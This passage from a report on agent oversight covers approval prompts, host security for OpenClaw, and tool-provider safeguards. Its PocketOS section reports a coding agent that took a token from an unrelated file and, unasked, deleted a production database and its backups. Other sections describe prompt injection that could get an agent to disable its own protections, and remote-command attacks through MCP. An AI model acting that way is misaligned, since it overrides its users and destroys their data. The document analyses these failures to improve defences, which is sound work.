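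The check does worse when the request is vague. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring the Permission Gate* that auto mode missed 81 per cent of the actions that exceeded the user's authority in a set of deliberately ambiguous tasks. They consider these tasks a different workload from Anthropic's and do not think their result contradicts its figure. The bookkeeper's request to clear out "old duplicates" was similarly ambiguous.

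Anthropic has since strengthened the check. After Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic examples, Anthropic gave the model more information about the environment it was protecting, and the miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. A second outside firm, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. That result is little evidence of how well the check works, because Anthropic's latest models resisted almost all attacks even with the permission checks off, when only 0.09 per cent succeeded.

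The automated check is much better than a tired person at stopping commands that look dangerous, but much less reliable at working out what a vague instruction permits. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That advice may be sound despite the 13.6 per cent figure, because the tester study measured something much closer to answering one of a long series of prompts than to reading a single important change carefully.

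### Whether better prompts would help

One argument for keeping the user in charge is that people miss dangerous actions because the prompts are bad. Anthropic's usage data offer some support for this. Users reject only 3 per cent of requests to take a single action, but 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval. Plans come up less often, use ordinary language and concern the user's own goals, so the user has something to say about them. But users often reject a plan just because they want it done differently. The figure shows that people engage with plans, but not that they would spot a dangerous step in one.

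The differences between browsers are better evidence, because the underlying threat was the same. Users clicked through 70.2 per cent of SSL warnings in Chrome but only 33.0 per cent in Firefox. Getting past a warning took three clicks in Firefox and one in Chrome. Firefox also saved exceptions by default, so its users saw fewer repeats of warnings they had already dismissed. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) reported a later field experiment in which the design of the warnings accounted for between a third and a half of the gap.

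Felt and colleagues then redesigned Chrome's warning with simple wording, a bright button for leaving the site and a less visible link for continuing. After its release, the share of warnings that users obeyed rose from 37 to 62 per cent. The new design steered users towards leaving the site but didn't inform them as intended. In surveys with more than 7,500 responses, comprehension of the threat stayed low for the new text and was also low for other browsers' warnings.

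Browser warnings can steer users effectively because the browser's maker knows which button it wants them to press. An agent's developer usually doesn't, since most actions that trigger an approval prompt are fine and refusing them all would make the product useless. To decide which prompts should highlight the "refuse" button, the developer needs software that can tell dangerous actions from safe ones, and that software could also block the dangerous ones directly.

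Approval prompts could also explain the action better. An ordinary prompt may show only the command. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Shall We Approve?* that the same command can have different effects in different workspaces, so a check based only on its text can miss the harm. Hossain and colleagues tested richer prompts on 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Some of the unsafe requests looked harmless in isolation, such as a request to send an approved recipient a file that the agent had built from data the user had said to keep private.

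Participants approved 55.0 per cent of the unsafe requests when shown a conventional approval prompt, and 24.2 per cent when the prompt restated the user's original instruction, listed the exact action and described its combined effect. Most of this large improvement came from supplying more information rather than from arranging it well, since a plain chronological log of events reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5 per cent. The further drop to 24.2 per cent could have been due to chance.

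Participants took a median of 33.2 seconds to answer the better prompt, compared with 16.3 for the conventional one, and rated the work as considerably more demanding. They also approved slightly fewer of the legitimate requests with the better prompt. At those speeds, 50 prompts would take nearly 28 minutes instead of 14. Each participant answered only 12, plus two for practice, so the study can't show whether they would have stayed as careful over a working day.

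In one experiment, showing users fewer approval prompts did not lead them to reject more of the actions that overstepped the agent's task. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people who don't work in software supervise the same simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet. One group was asked about every action. For another group, a model let routine actions through and asked about only 10, including all 7 that went too far. This group approved 46 per cent of the overreaching actions, compared with 40 per cent in the group asked about all 18.

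A third group wrote its own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. For 114 of their 140 rules, these participants chose "ask", though "never" was also an option. They approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, 133 had a participant's explicit approval. The participants felt no less in control than the other groups did. Not every approval was a mistake, since someone may be glad of a $25 airport lounge pass they never requested. But the results give little support to the idea that people who choose to be asked will use the question as a safeguard.

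The table compares these experiments. It counts an action as bad if it was dangerous, broke the user's instructions or went beyond the task.

| Experiment and condition | Bad actions among the prompts | Share of bad actions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all testers | One per session | 13.6% |
| Anthropic, after 50 or more prompts | One per session | About 5% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
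| Hossain and colleagues, fullest prompt | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |
| Yan, every action needs approval | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Yan, model picks the prompts | 7 of 10 | 53.9% |

The people and tasks differed too much for a strict comparison, but participants refused far more when bad requests were common and the session was short. In everyday use, by contrast, users see many approval prompts and very few of them matter. Better prompts would probably help there, but the 75.8 per cent is more likely to be the upper end of what they can achieve than a typical result, and it still leaves about a quarter of the bad actions approved.

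### What a click is evidence of

Consent is informed when a person understands what they are agreeing to and has a realistic chance to refuse. A recorded click on "allow" proves that a prompt appeared and somebody accepted it. Its strength as evidence of informed consent depends on the prompt and on how many others came before it.

When an agent asks the person who ordered goods to approve a $400 payment to a named supplier, and asks only once, that person can understand the request in a few seconds and knows better than any vendor whether it is right. It's fair to treat their approval as a real decision. The bookkeeper's prompt also depended on knowledge that only the owner had, but it hid the relevant fact among 6,000 file names. The owner could have used that knowledge if the prompt had shown that 40 of the files had changed that week. Approving a short command that runs a script is even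 weaker evidence of a real decision, because the user sees the script's name but not what it will do.

A user who approves one step also hasn't necessarily consented to everything that step completes. Someone who agrees to send a report to an auditor hasn't agreed to disclose the private records that the agent copied into it earlier. Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, since they may reflect fatigue. Anthropic similarly counts it as an error when its software's automated check takes approval of one action as permission for another like it. A vendor that applies this standard to its software will find it hard to argue that a customer's fiftieth approval was carefully considered.

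A user who turns off approval prompts by starting Claude Code with the "dangerously-skip-permissions" option has made a deliberate choice, and the option's name warns of the danger. This is arguably better evidence of accepting a risk than any number of routine approvals. But people make that choice partly because there are so many prompts, and the developer decides how many there are. Consent is weakest for a new user who starts in the default auto mode without choosing it.

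Agent developers may now find it harder to claim that they expected users to stop dangerous commands. Before August 2026, a developer could say that it relied on users to do this and had no strong reason to doubt that they would. Anthropic has since published figures, which its competitors can also read, showing that most of its testers did not stop such commands.

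## Whether users keep the host secure

A secure host limits the damage when a user approves the wrong action or an automated check lets one through. If the bookkeeper's agent can reach only copies of old invoices, it can't delete the live ledgers, even if the owner approves the deletion. OpenClaw's trust model relies on host security to contain a manipulated AI model.

### What the work involves

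The table lists the main tasks and what OpenClaw does about each by default. OpenClaw is a useful example because users run it on their own machines and several companies have measured how they run it.

| Task | Skill it needs | Upkeep | OpenClaw's default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the agent its own account or machine | Basic computer administration | Low after set-up | No help: the agent usually has all the user's own rights |
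| Run it in a sandbox | Knowing which files and connections each job needs | Changes with the jobs | No help: off for the main session |
| Use narrow credentials | Finding the right permission settings in every connected service | Replacing and cancelling keys | Little help: the user picks the keys |
| Install security updates | Little | Constant | Partial help: the project issues fixes in new releases |
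| Keep the control panel off the public internet | Little on a home computer, some networking for remote access | A check after each change | Helps on an ordinary installation, but not in a container |
| Vet add-ons | Reading code | Every add-on and every new version | Little help: the user decides what to trust |

OpenClaw's *Security* describes these defaults as conservative and tells users who keep them that they are "in good shape". That is a fair description of network access, since the control panel accepts connections only from the same machine, and on most chat services a stranger who messages the agent gets a pairing code instead of an answer. It is less accurate for the agent's power over the host. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an unsandboxed OpenClaw can edit its own settings and code, so a prompt injection could in theory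 get the agent to switch off its own protections. Users therefore can't assume that a host they have hardened will stay that way.

Completing one of these tasks can also make another harder. A careful user might run OpenClaw in a container, a packaged environment that separates a program from the rest of the machine. But OpenClaw's container images accept outside connections by default, so the user has to secure a network connection that an ordinary installation would have kept closed.

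Installing updates takes little skill, but users have to keep doing it. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counted 470 security advisories, or notices of flaws, between 31 January and 15 April, which is more than six a day. One update can fix many flaws, so users don't have to read every advisory, but an installation that isn't updated for a month will lack many fixes. OpenClaw had probably improved by September. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) describes an outside audit that found 24 flaws, none of them critical, which the project fixed in new releases.

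Add-ons are the hardest part of the system for an ordinary user to secure, because someone like a bookkeeper has no practical way to tell a malicious add-on from a real one. OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills, can contain code that reads files and uses the internet. Fortune (2026) reported that attackers had put 14 fake skills on ClawHub, the project's add-on site, within days. The skills were disguised as cryptocurrency trading tools and infected the computers of people who installed them. In June, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described more, including two that stole information from Macs.

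### What internet scans found

Scanning companies connect to public internet addresses and record what software responds. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* gives one of the earliest counts of OpenClaw control panels, the web pages from which an operator directs the agent. Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* reports scans by the security-ratings company Bitsight, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives figures from Bitsight's competitor SecurityScorecard. Pogorelec's *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026) and Sabin's *Companies are building with AI* (2026) report later counts by Censys.

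| Scanner | Date in 2026 | What it counted | Exposed installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | Web pages titled with either of the agent's two earlier names | 21,639 |
| Bitsight | 27 January to 8 February | Distinct installations seen in daily scans of the default port | More than 30,000 |
| SecurityScorecard | Early February | Installations, at 28,663 internet addresses | 40,214 |
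| Censys | 7 April | Control panels | 85,478 |
| Censys | July | Control panels | More than 54,000 |

These methods differ too much for the table to show a single trend. Bitsight added up everything it saw over 13 days, including installations that had since gone offline, while Censys' January search left out pages already using the new name OpenClaw. In *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*, CyberDesserts (2026) compared the 63,070 live installations it found in Censys data on 31 March with a February figure from SecurityScorecard, and concluded that exposure had halved. Censys' own counts, however, rose until at least April and had fallen by more than a third by July. *ASTELD* (2026) repeats a figure of over 500,000 for late March, about eight times the CyberDesserts count.

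The scans can't measure what share of users secure their hosts. The counts leave out anyone who keeps the panel on their own machine, and nobody has published a reliable total of installations to compare them with. An exposed panel also isn't necessarily open to everyone, since most of those Censys found in January still required an access token. The counts do establish that tens of thousands of installations were reachable from the internet, which the default setting would have prevented.

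SecurityScorecard found that attackers could run their own code on the host machines of 12,812 of its 40,214 installations, or 32 per cent, and take them over. Infosecurity Magazine put the share of installations with any vulnerability at 63 per cent, while SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* put it at 35.4 per cent at the time of writing. SecurityScorecard updated its data every 15 minutes, which may explain part of the gap. MITRE (2026), a US research organisation, recorded a January case in which a researcher found hundreds of exposed panels, and classed the result as access to credentials and the ability to run commands. Attackers also look for these machines. Cruz quotes the operators of a decoy, who saw the first probes within minutes.

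Better data on updates exist for n8n, a program that businesses use to connect AI agents to other services and that stores the credentials for those services. Hinton (2026), in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers*, reports that Censys could read the version number on 89 per cent of 113,926 exposed servers. Of those servers, 76 per cent ran a version with at least one critical flaw, and the median server was about four months out of date. Some flaws need particular settings, so running a flawed version doesn't prove that an attacker could get in, but excluding those flaws lowered the figure only to 75.9 per cent.

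### Rules that get in the way

In *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999), Anne Adams and Angela Sasse studied how employees handled passwords, using a questionnaire and interviews in two organisations. They found that many of the rules didn't fit the work, though security departments tended to see rule-breaking as carelessness. People who had to remember several passwords and change them often wrote them down or chose ones that were easy to guess, and people who worked in groups saw little sense in individual passwords for shared files. Security staff had also told employees little about the threats, leaving them to guess which precautions mattered.

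Cruz's account of how OpenClaw panels end up on the internet fits this closely. A user wants to reach the assistant from a phone, but by default OpenClaw accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. The safe solution is a private network connection, which many users have never set up. So the user tells OpenClaw to accept outside connections and gets an error message naming a setting that turns off one of the protections. Changing that setting is much easier than learning about private networks. Other users put a second program in front of OpenClaw to pass on outside traffic, which makes every visitor appear to be on the local machine. After the settings change, OpenClaw still required a password or token, but it accepted the single letter "a" as one.

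These users are relying on the agent's main selling point, that it is available anywhere. An easy and safe way to connect from a phone would solve their problem, but a stricter warning would not.

### Whether training helps

The best evidence on security advice comes from training against phishing emails. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed a randomised experiment in which UC San Diego Health sent simulated phishing emails to 19,789 employees over eight months in 2023. Employees in four of the five groups saw training material if they clicked on the link, and the control group saw only an error page.

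Anti-phishing training lowered the average failure rate by 1.7 percentage points, from roughly 14 per cent to 12. The content of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2 per cent of recipients clicked on a fake request about their Outlook password, but 30.8 per cent clicked on a fake notice about a change to the vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56 per cent of employees clicked at least once. Ho and colleagues found no significant link between clicking and how recently an employee had completed the hospital's compulsory annual course.

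More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and people formally completed fewer than a quarter of them. Those who finished interactive exercises were 19 per cent less likely to click later, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

Unlike phishing training, a guide to securing an agent reaches people who have just chosen to install something and may want to set it up properly, and it asks them to change a few settings rather than to be constantly suspicious. Even so, the experiment is a reason not to assume that users have followed published advice. Its participants had an employer that required training and a security team that ran it, and most OpenClaw users have neither.

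### When ignoring advice makes sense

Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argued in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that users who ignore security advice are often being rational. Following the advice takes time every day from everyone who follows it, while only a few of them would otherwise have become victims. In Herley's example, an attack hits 1 per cent of users a year and each victim loses 10 hours, so the average loss is six minutes per user a year. Even advice that prevented the attack completely would waste more time than it saved if it took each user more than about one second a day. In Herley's view, experts miss this because they treat users' time as free.

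How much work a restricted key justifies depends on how much the user could lose. In the earlier example, the key cut the bookkeeping practice's yearly chance of a $100,000 loss from 4 per cent to 1 per cent, which saved an average of $3,000 a year. If the owner's time is worth $60 an hour, that justifies up to 50 hours of work a year. For someone at home whose lost files would cost $500 to replace, the same reduction saves $15 a year, or 15 minutes of work at the same hourly rate. Setting up restricted keys for email, calendar and storage would probably take longer than that.

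Herley's argument has two weaknesses when applied to agents. First, users need a rough idea of the risk to choose sensibly, and neither the bookkeeper nor the home user has any figures on how often agents like theirs delete the wrong files. Second, the harm can fall on people other than the user. If an attacker takes over a home user's agent and uses the machine to attack others, most of the damage falls on strangers. The leaked payroll folder harms the waiter, whose loss the bookkeeper may never consider. Skipping a precaution can therefore be rational for the user but leave people worse off overall.

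### Professional administrators

Professionals do not do much better, which suggests that lack of skill is not the main problem. From January 2024 to May 2026, Censys tracked four products that organisations run on their own servers: Jenkins, which builds and tests software; Cleo MFT, which transfers files; Microsoft SharePoint Server; and Telerik Report Server. Pogorelec reports that 5 to 9 per cent of exposed Jenkins servers moved to a newer version each month, and that this rate changed little when someone disclosed a flaw.

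Cleo's customers reacted much more strongly. According to Hinton, a median of only 1.9 per cent of servers upgraded each month before late October 2024. The rate rose to 38.4 per cent after a critical flaw was disclosed, and by January, after reports of attacks, 63 per cent had moved to a newer version. This fits Herley's argument, because upgrading took the same work as before while the expected harm from not upgrading rose sharply. Hinton also cites a survey by the security company Chainguard in which many organisations admitted knowingly leaving flaws unfixed, which suggests that some of them also weigh the work of fixing flaws against the expected harm.

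The Jenkins figures fit less well, since administrators there barely responded to new information about the danger. Adams and Sasse would look for a practical obstacle to upgrading, such as having to test every change first, but the scans don't record why administrators waited. Neither theory explains why, for all four products, the share of servers on the oldest versions changed by about one percentage point or less in two and a half years. Those servers are probably abandoned, so nobody is there to weigh the advice or find it unworkable. Forgotten OpenClaw experiments on cheap rented servers may end up the same way. Automatic updates might help keep those servers secure, but a better manual wouldn't, because nobody would be there to read it.

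These figures cover only servers that anyone on the internet can reach. They leave out administrators who keep their servers behind a firewall and are probably more careful than average. Still, the figures show that skilled professionals don't always maintain their servers promptly. Large companies also neglect simpler steps. In 2024, for example, thieves broke into Snowflake customers' accounts that lacked two-step login.

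### What happens when the vendor does the work

Two-step login asks for a second proof of identity, such as a tap on a phone, after the password. Fortune (2021) reported that Google offered it for years and encouraged people to enrol. However, Grzegorz Milka, a Google engineer, told a security conference in January 2018 that fewer than 10 per cent of active accounts used it.

In 2021 Google began turning on two-step verification (2SV) for people automatically. Kim (2022), in *Making you safer with 2SV*, reported that the company had enrolled more than 150 million people this way and seen 50 per cent fewer compromised accounts among them. 9to5Google quoted the company as comparing these accounts with "those not enrolled". The comparison wasn't randomised, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. Engadget's *Google says default 2FA cut account breaches in half* noted that Google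 didn't disclose how many accounts attackers had compromised. The new default's effect on enrolment, 150 million accounts in months, is much clearer than its exact effect on break-ins.

Agent developers can't copy this approach for every task. Nearly everyone benefits from the same second login step, but the right sandbox depends on the agent's task, and no developer can guess which folders a bookkeeper's agent needs. A developer can still start with a narrow sandbox and let users widen it, as OpenAI does with Codex. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register, OpenClaw's August release simplified installation and added a sandbox for untrusted code, but left it off by default.

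### Consumers, small firms and large enterprises

Consumers have the least skill and, by Herley's calculation, often the least reason to spend time securing the host. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, wrote that "most non-techies should not install this", a warning that Cruz repeats. Simpler installation makes that warning less effective, because difficulty helped keep such people away. Consumers will usually keep the default settings unless those settings stop the agent from doing what they bought it for.

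A small firm often has no more skill than a consumer but faces the losses of a business. The eight-person practice would save money if it could set up and maintain a restricted key in fewer than 50 hours a year, but nobody there knows how, and the owner may not know it needs doing. The practice could pay a consultant or use an agent that runs on the vendor's machines. No scan shows how well firms of this size secure their hosts. Bitsight sorts exposed installations by industry, and its largest group is technology, which includes cloud hosts, so a small firm that rents a server can be counted as part of the hosting company.

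Insurers may notice the problem before the owner does. Hinton describes a service that lets insurers scan a customer's public systems for AI software without asking the customer, who may not know the software is there. The scan can find an exposed panel but not an unrestricted key.

Large enterprises can hire specialists, test updates and block unapproved software centrally, so they don't need every employee to read a guide. Their weak point is software that employees install without telling anyone. Bitsight found exposed OpenClaw installations in finance, healthcare and government. As CyberDesserts notes, a company that scans only its own registered addresses will miss an agent on an employee's personal cloud account, even if that agent holds work credentials.

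It would be reasonable to expect a bank to find and update its known agents within days. Applying that standard to someone who installed an assistant to sort holiday photos would mean blaming them for not doing work that professional administrators often neglect. A standard low enough for that person would be too low for the bank. Setting a standard for the bookkeeping practice is harder, because its clients' records need as much protection as the bank's, but its owner has the same tools as a home user.

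## What tool providers control

A tool provider's safeguards apply whichever agent calls the service and however badly the user has secured the host. A customer of a storage company who never learns to set up a restricted key still depends on those safeguards when an agent uses an unrestricted one. The provider determines how narrowly a credential can limit access, whether a deletion needs a second step, how long customers can undo it, where backups are stored and what the logs record. Narrow credentials and second steps mainly lower the chance of a loss, while undo periods and backups limit its size. Logs help people work out afterwards what happened.

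### The PocketOS loss

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's live database. The agent was Cursor, made by a company of the same name and running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud host, has confirmed that it hosted the database and that the deletion came through its API, the interface other programs use to send it instructions.

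The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Crane, posted the next day. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it found a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of cloud storage, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It looked for a key that would allow the deletion and found a Railway token in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains.

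The agent then sent Railway a single deletion request. Railway's API accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately, with no confirmation step. The volume held the production database, and its backups were deleted with it. Crane says it took nine seconds.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model asked to account for a mistake will write something plausible whether or not it matches what happened. The command is better evidence, and both Crane and Railway published it.

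Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, in a public post within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell PocketOS whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were, so Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

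Crane and Cooper made contact on Sunday, and Railway restored the data within 30 minutes, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, ABC News, 2026). *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) described the restoration as "apparently in full". PocketOS and its customers still lost most of a weekend to emergency work.

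Each party had missed a precaution, although the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

| Party | Missed precaution | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS (business user) | Left a powerful token where the agent could read it, and had no recent backup outside the volume | Crane's own account |
| Railway (tool provider) | Deleted immediately through the API, and made it easy to create a token with too much access | Railway acknowledged both |
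| Cursor (agent developer) | Did not stop a destructive command that nobody had requested | Crane's account |
| Anthropic (model developer) | Supplied a model that acted on an unchecked guess | Inferred from Crane's account |

Crane argues that Cursor advertised protection against destructive commands and that PocketOS had written safety rules into its project settings. Those rules were text instructions to the model, and Crane concludes that the barrier has to be in software that can refuse a request. At the time of their reports, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, and ABC News had asked both companies for comment.

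Crane doesn't say whether Cursor was running with automatic approval, which could affect PocketOS's share of the blame. In *Critical incident*, a thread on Cursor's forum about a different deletion, a reply explains that Cursor's protection for files outside the project covers its editing tools but not terminal commands. The reply advises the user to turn off automatic approval, which lets the agent run destructive commands without asking. But an approval prompt might not have saved PocketOS, because the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. A developer reading it would have seen that it would delete something, but not that it would delete the production database.

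Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had used a token with full permissions on an old part of the API. By that description, both the agent and the token were the customer's responsibility. Abdelwahab was more willing to accept fault in Railway's own blog post, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writing that a narrower type of token existed but that the set-up process didn't make the right choice obvious.

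Railway could probably have prevented most of this loss with the least effort. Customers who deleted a volume through its web dashboard already had 48 hours to undo it, and Railway extended this delay to the API within days of the incident. If it had done so earlier, PocketOS could have reversed the deletion on Friday afternoon. PocketOS could also have prevented the loss by keeping the token elsewhere, but every other customer with a similar token would have had to discover the danger separately. Hindsight makes the need for the delay look more obvious than it was, though Railway had already judged it worthwhile for dashboard users.

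### How narrow a credential can be

Railway lets customers limit where a token works. According to Railway's *Public API*, an account token covers everything the user can reach, a workspace token covers one workspace, and a project token covers one environment within a project. PocketOS had an account token. Crane's complaint that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning all-powerful, is overstated because narrower tokens existed.

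Crane was right, however, that customers could not limit these tokens by operation. PocketOS needed a token that could only change domains. A project token for the staging environment would have kept the agent away from production. But if the domains belonged to production services, PocketOS would have needed a production token, which might also have been able to delete the volume.

Other providers limit tokens by operation. In January 2026, Cloudflare (2026) added a permission that lets a token terminate users' sessions without giving it broader permission to change settings. It also separated permission to read certain user records from permission to write them. An agent that found such a token could use it only for the permitted operation, even in production.

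Railway does offer finer permissions through OAuth, a system that lets a user grant an outside application limited access without handing over a key. Railway (2026) announced this option in January, three months before the loss, and let users choose which workspaces or projects to share. But developers can also create personal tokens for themselves, the kind of key likely to end up in a forgotten file. In *API token cannot perform serviceDelete mutation despite personal token with broad capability*, a customer, brezzy1337, asked why a token could create services but not delete them. A Railway employee replied that OAuth tokens need an administrator-level permission for deletions, whereas personal tokens bypass that check.

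The customer also asked for tokens limited to reading or to a list of named operations. Such tokens take work to design, and more permission options give users more ways to choose badly. Someone whose token fails will often replace it with one that has broader access. In *Project-token permission for service instance configuration mutations*, a thread on Railway's forum, a community member advised that a project token couldn't change certain service settings and that a workspace token was the narrowest one that could. The person asking wanted to give a program the least access that would work, but had to give it access to a whole workspace.

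Railway now encourages people to connect agents through its MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and limits agents to chosen projects and a fixed set of tools. An agent can still misuse any tool it has, so Abdelwahab's claim that with these tools "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" is too strong. The server also protects customers only when the agent uses it. The PocketOS agent called the API directly with a key it had found on the user's machine.

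Agent developers can sometimes themselves limit what a tool provider's credential allows. When Claude Code runs in a cloud session on Anthropic's machines, Anthropic gives it a credential that works only for that session. Anthropic also blocks any attempt to delete a branch of the user's code on GitHub. A developer can't protect a credential this way if the user has left it in a file on a laptop.

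### Confirmation and undo

Crane wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a reply to a text message or an email. But many programs that call Railway's API run unattended. Abdelwahab describes the long-standing contract as one in which a program proves its identity and sends an instruction, and the API carries it out. If a company's software deletes temporary test databases every night, requiring a reply to a text message for each deletion would stop the process until someone answered.

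A provider could require confirmation only for deleting production databases. Companies seldom delete those, so people might take the request seriously, as browser users did with warnings that were rare and usually right. The provider would need to know which databases were in production, and customers do not always label them.

A delay before an action becomes permanent avoids much of this difficulty because nobody has to judge the action beforehand. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) announced that volumes deleted through the API can now be recovered for 48 hours. Automated programs can run as before, and the customer has time to notice a mistake.

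A two-day undo period was ample for PocketOS, which noticed the deletion within minutes, but it would be too short for some small businesses. If the bookkeeping practice stored its ledgers under the same limit and its agent deleted them at six on a Friday evening, the undo period would end before staff returned at nine on Monday morning, 63 hours later. The 30 days in the earlier storage example would cover a weekend and most holidays. A longer period costs more in storage, and some customers need data erased sooner, for instance when a client has asked them to delete personal records. The undo period also gives less protection if the agent's credential can end it early, so a provider should require a different credential for permanent deletion.

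### Backups and logs

Railway's *Backups* explains that customers can schedule daily copies, kept for six days, and weekly or monthly copies, kept for longer. It also lists a limitation: "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Customers can therefore use these copies to recover if software corrupts their data, but not if an agent wipes the whole volume. Crane complains that Railway buried this limitation in its documentation, and it does appear only in a list of caveats at the end of the page.

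Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for events such as hardware failure or natural disaster. Abdelwahab says the old API route marked PocketOS's own backups as deleted too, so they looked unavailable on the dashboard. Railway now delays that step as well. Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copy Railway restored, but a usable one clearly survived the weekend while Crane was rebuilding bookings from payment records. A clear answer on Friday evening would have saved much of that work, which is why Crane also wants providers to publish how quickly they will recover lost data.

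After reading Crane's post, sungkhum asked on Railway's forum, in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, what the company would change. Another customer in the thread had already responded by adding a separate backup system. This is a sensible precaution, but the people who take it are those who happened to hear about PocketOS.

Logs matter most if the parties later disagree. Railway's API treated the agent's request like one from a person or an automated program. When an agent uses its owner's token, a log that records only the token can't show whether the owner or the agent sent the request. The owner would need records from the agent developer to prove which one did. Anthropic logs all operations in its cloud sessions, which helps if the agent ran there. A tool provider can help by making it easy to give each agent its own credential, as IMDA recommends, and by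 recording which credential each request used.

Railway attaches a reference number to every API error so its support staff can find the request. The PocketOS deletion produced no error because the token allowed it.

### The dispute over MCP's software kits

Some tools run on the user's machine instead of on a provider's servers. MCP supports these through a connection method called STDIO, in which the agent product starts the tool as a local program, using a command stored in the product's settings. Developers usually build this feature with MCP's official software kits, which run whatever command they receive.

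In spring 2026, the security company OX Security argued that this was a design flaw and that every product built on the kits inherited it. In *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, the company describes running commands on six live commercial platforms. Its researchers made more than 30 reports to affected projects, which led to at least ten vulnerabilities being publicly catalogued.

OX also cites 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable servers. Those figures indicate how widely developers use the kits, but they are poor measures of the danger because one developer may download a kit many times and 200,000 is an upper estimate. OX counted about 7,000 servers that anyone could reach from the internet.

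Anthropic called the behaviour "expected" and declined to change the protocol. LangChain, which makes a popular kit for building agents, gave the same answer, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*. ITPro also quotes Anthropic telling OX that this was not a valid vulnerability because "it requires explicit user permission for the file change". OX says Anthropic added that the design was a secure default and that developers were responsible for cleaning the input. OX is Anthropic's critic in this dispute and the only source for that addition.

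Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* supports a similar position. According to the policy, a malicious local tool can run any code once someone has started it. The policy states that the local connection "is not a sandbox" and leaves isolation to whoever deploys a tool with reduced privileges.

Anthropic's best defense is that a start command exists to start programs. If an attacker controls the program, checking the command achieves little, because the program itself can contain the harmful code. According to *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, Anthropic's strongest technical point is that sanitizing the command would either break the connection or move the problem one layer down. A software developer commenting on Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* made the same argument and held companies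 responsible if they let malicious add-ons into their marketplaces.

Anthropic's defence is convincing when a user installs a malicious tool. It is less convincing when a web product lets a stranger's input reach the start command, because the owner of the machine never chose that program. OX found several products with this weakness. It also reported that an attack on Windsurf, a code editor, needed no action from the user, so the user's permission could not have been a safeguard. Where a prompt does appear, the defence depends on people refusing dangerous requests, and 86 per cent of the testers in Anthropic's own later study approved one.

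OX's main argument is about who can fix the problem with the least effort. "Developers are not security engineers," its researchers told ITPro, and tens of thousands of them can't each be expected to find and repair the same weakness. If 200 projects each spent 20 hours on it, the total would be 4,000 hours, and some projects would still get it wrong. Changing the kits could take far less time, if the change worked.

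The *Ox Security Report* by flyingpenguin lists four changes that OX proposed. The kits would run only commands declared in a fixed file and block high-risk programs by default. A developer would have to switch on a "dangerous mode" before a product could build start commands from changing input. Marketplaces would require security declarations signed by developers whose identity they had verified.

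Blocking certain programs looks like the weakest of these, because OX's researchers got round such restrictions in two products, Flowise and Upsonic. The dangerous mode is more promising because it wouldn't affect ordinary tools or depend on detecting harmful commands. A careless developer could still switch it on, but would have to notice the risk first, and an injured customer could later cite that choice as evidence of fault.

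Without a change to the kits, developers had to protect each product separately. OX listed ten products, three as patched (LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT), one with a warning and six as "reported". "Reported" means that OX had told the developers, some of whom may have fixed their products later. Tom's Hardware listed DocsGPT as unpatched, so at least one status was uncertain.

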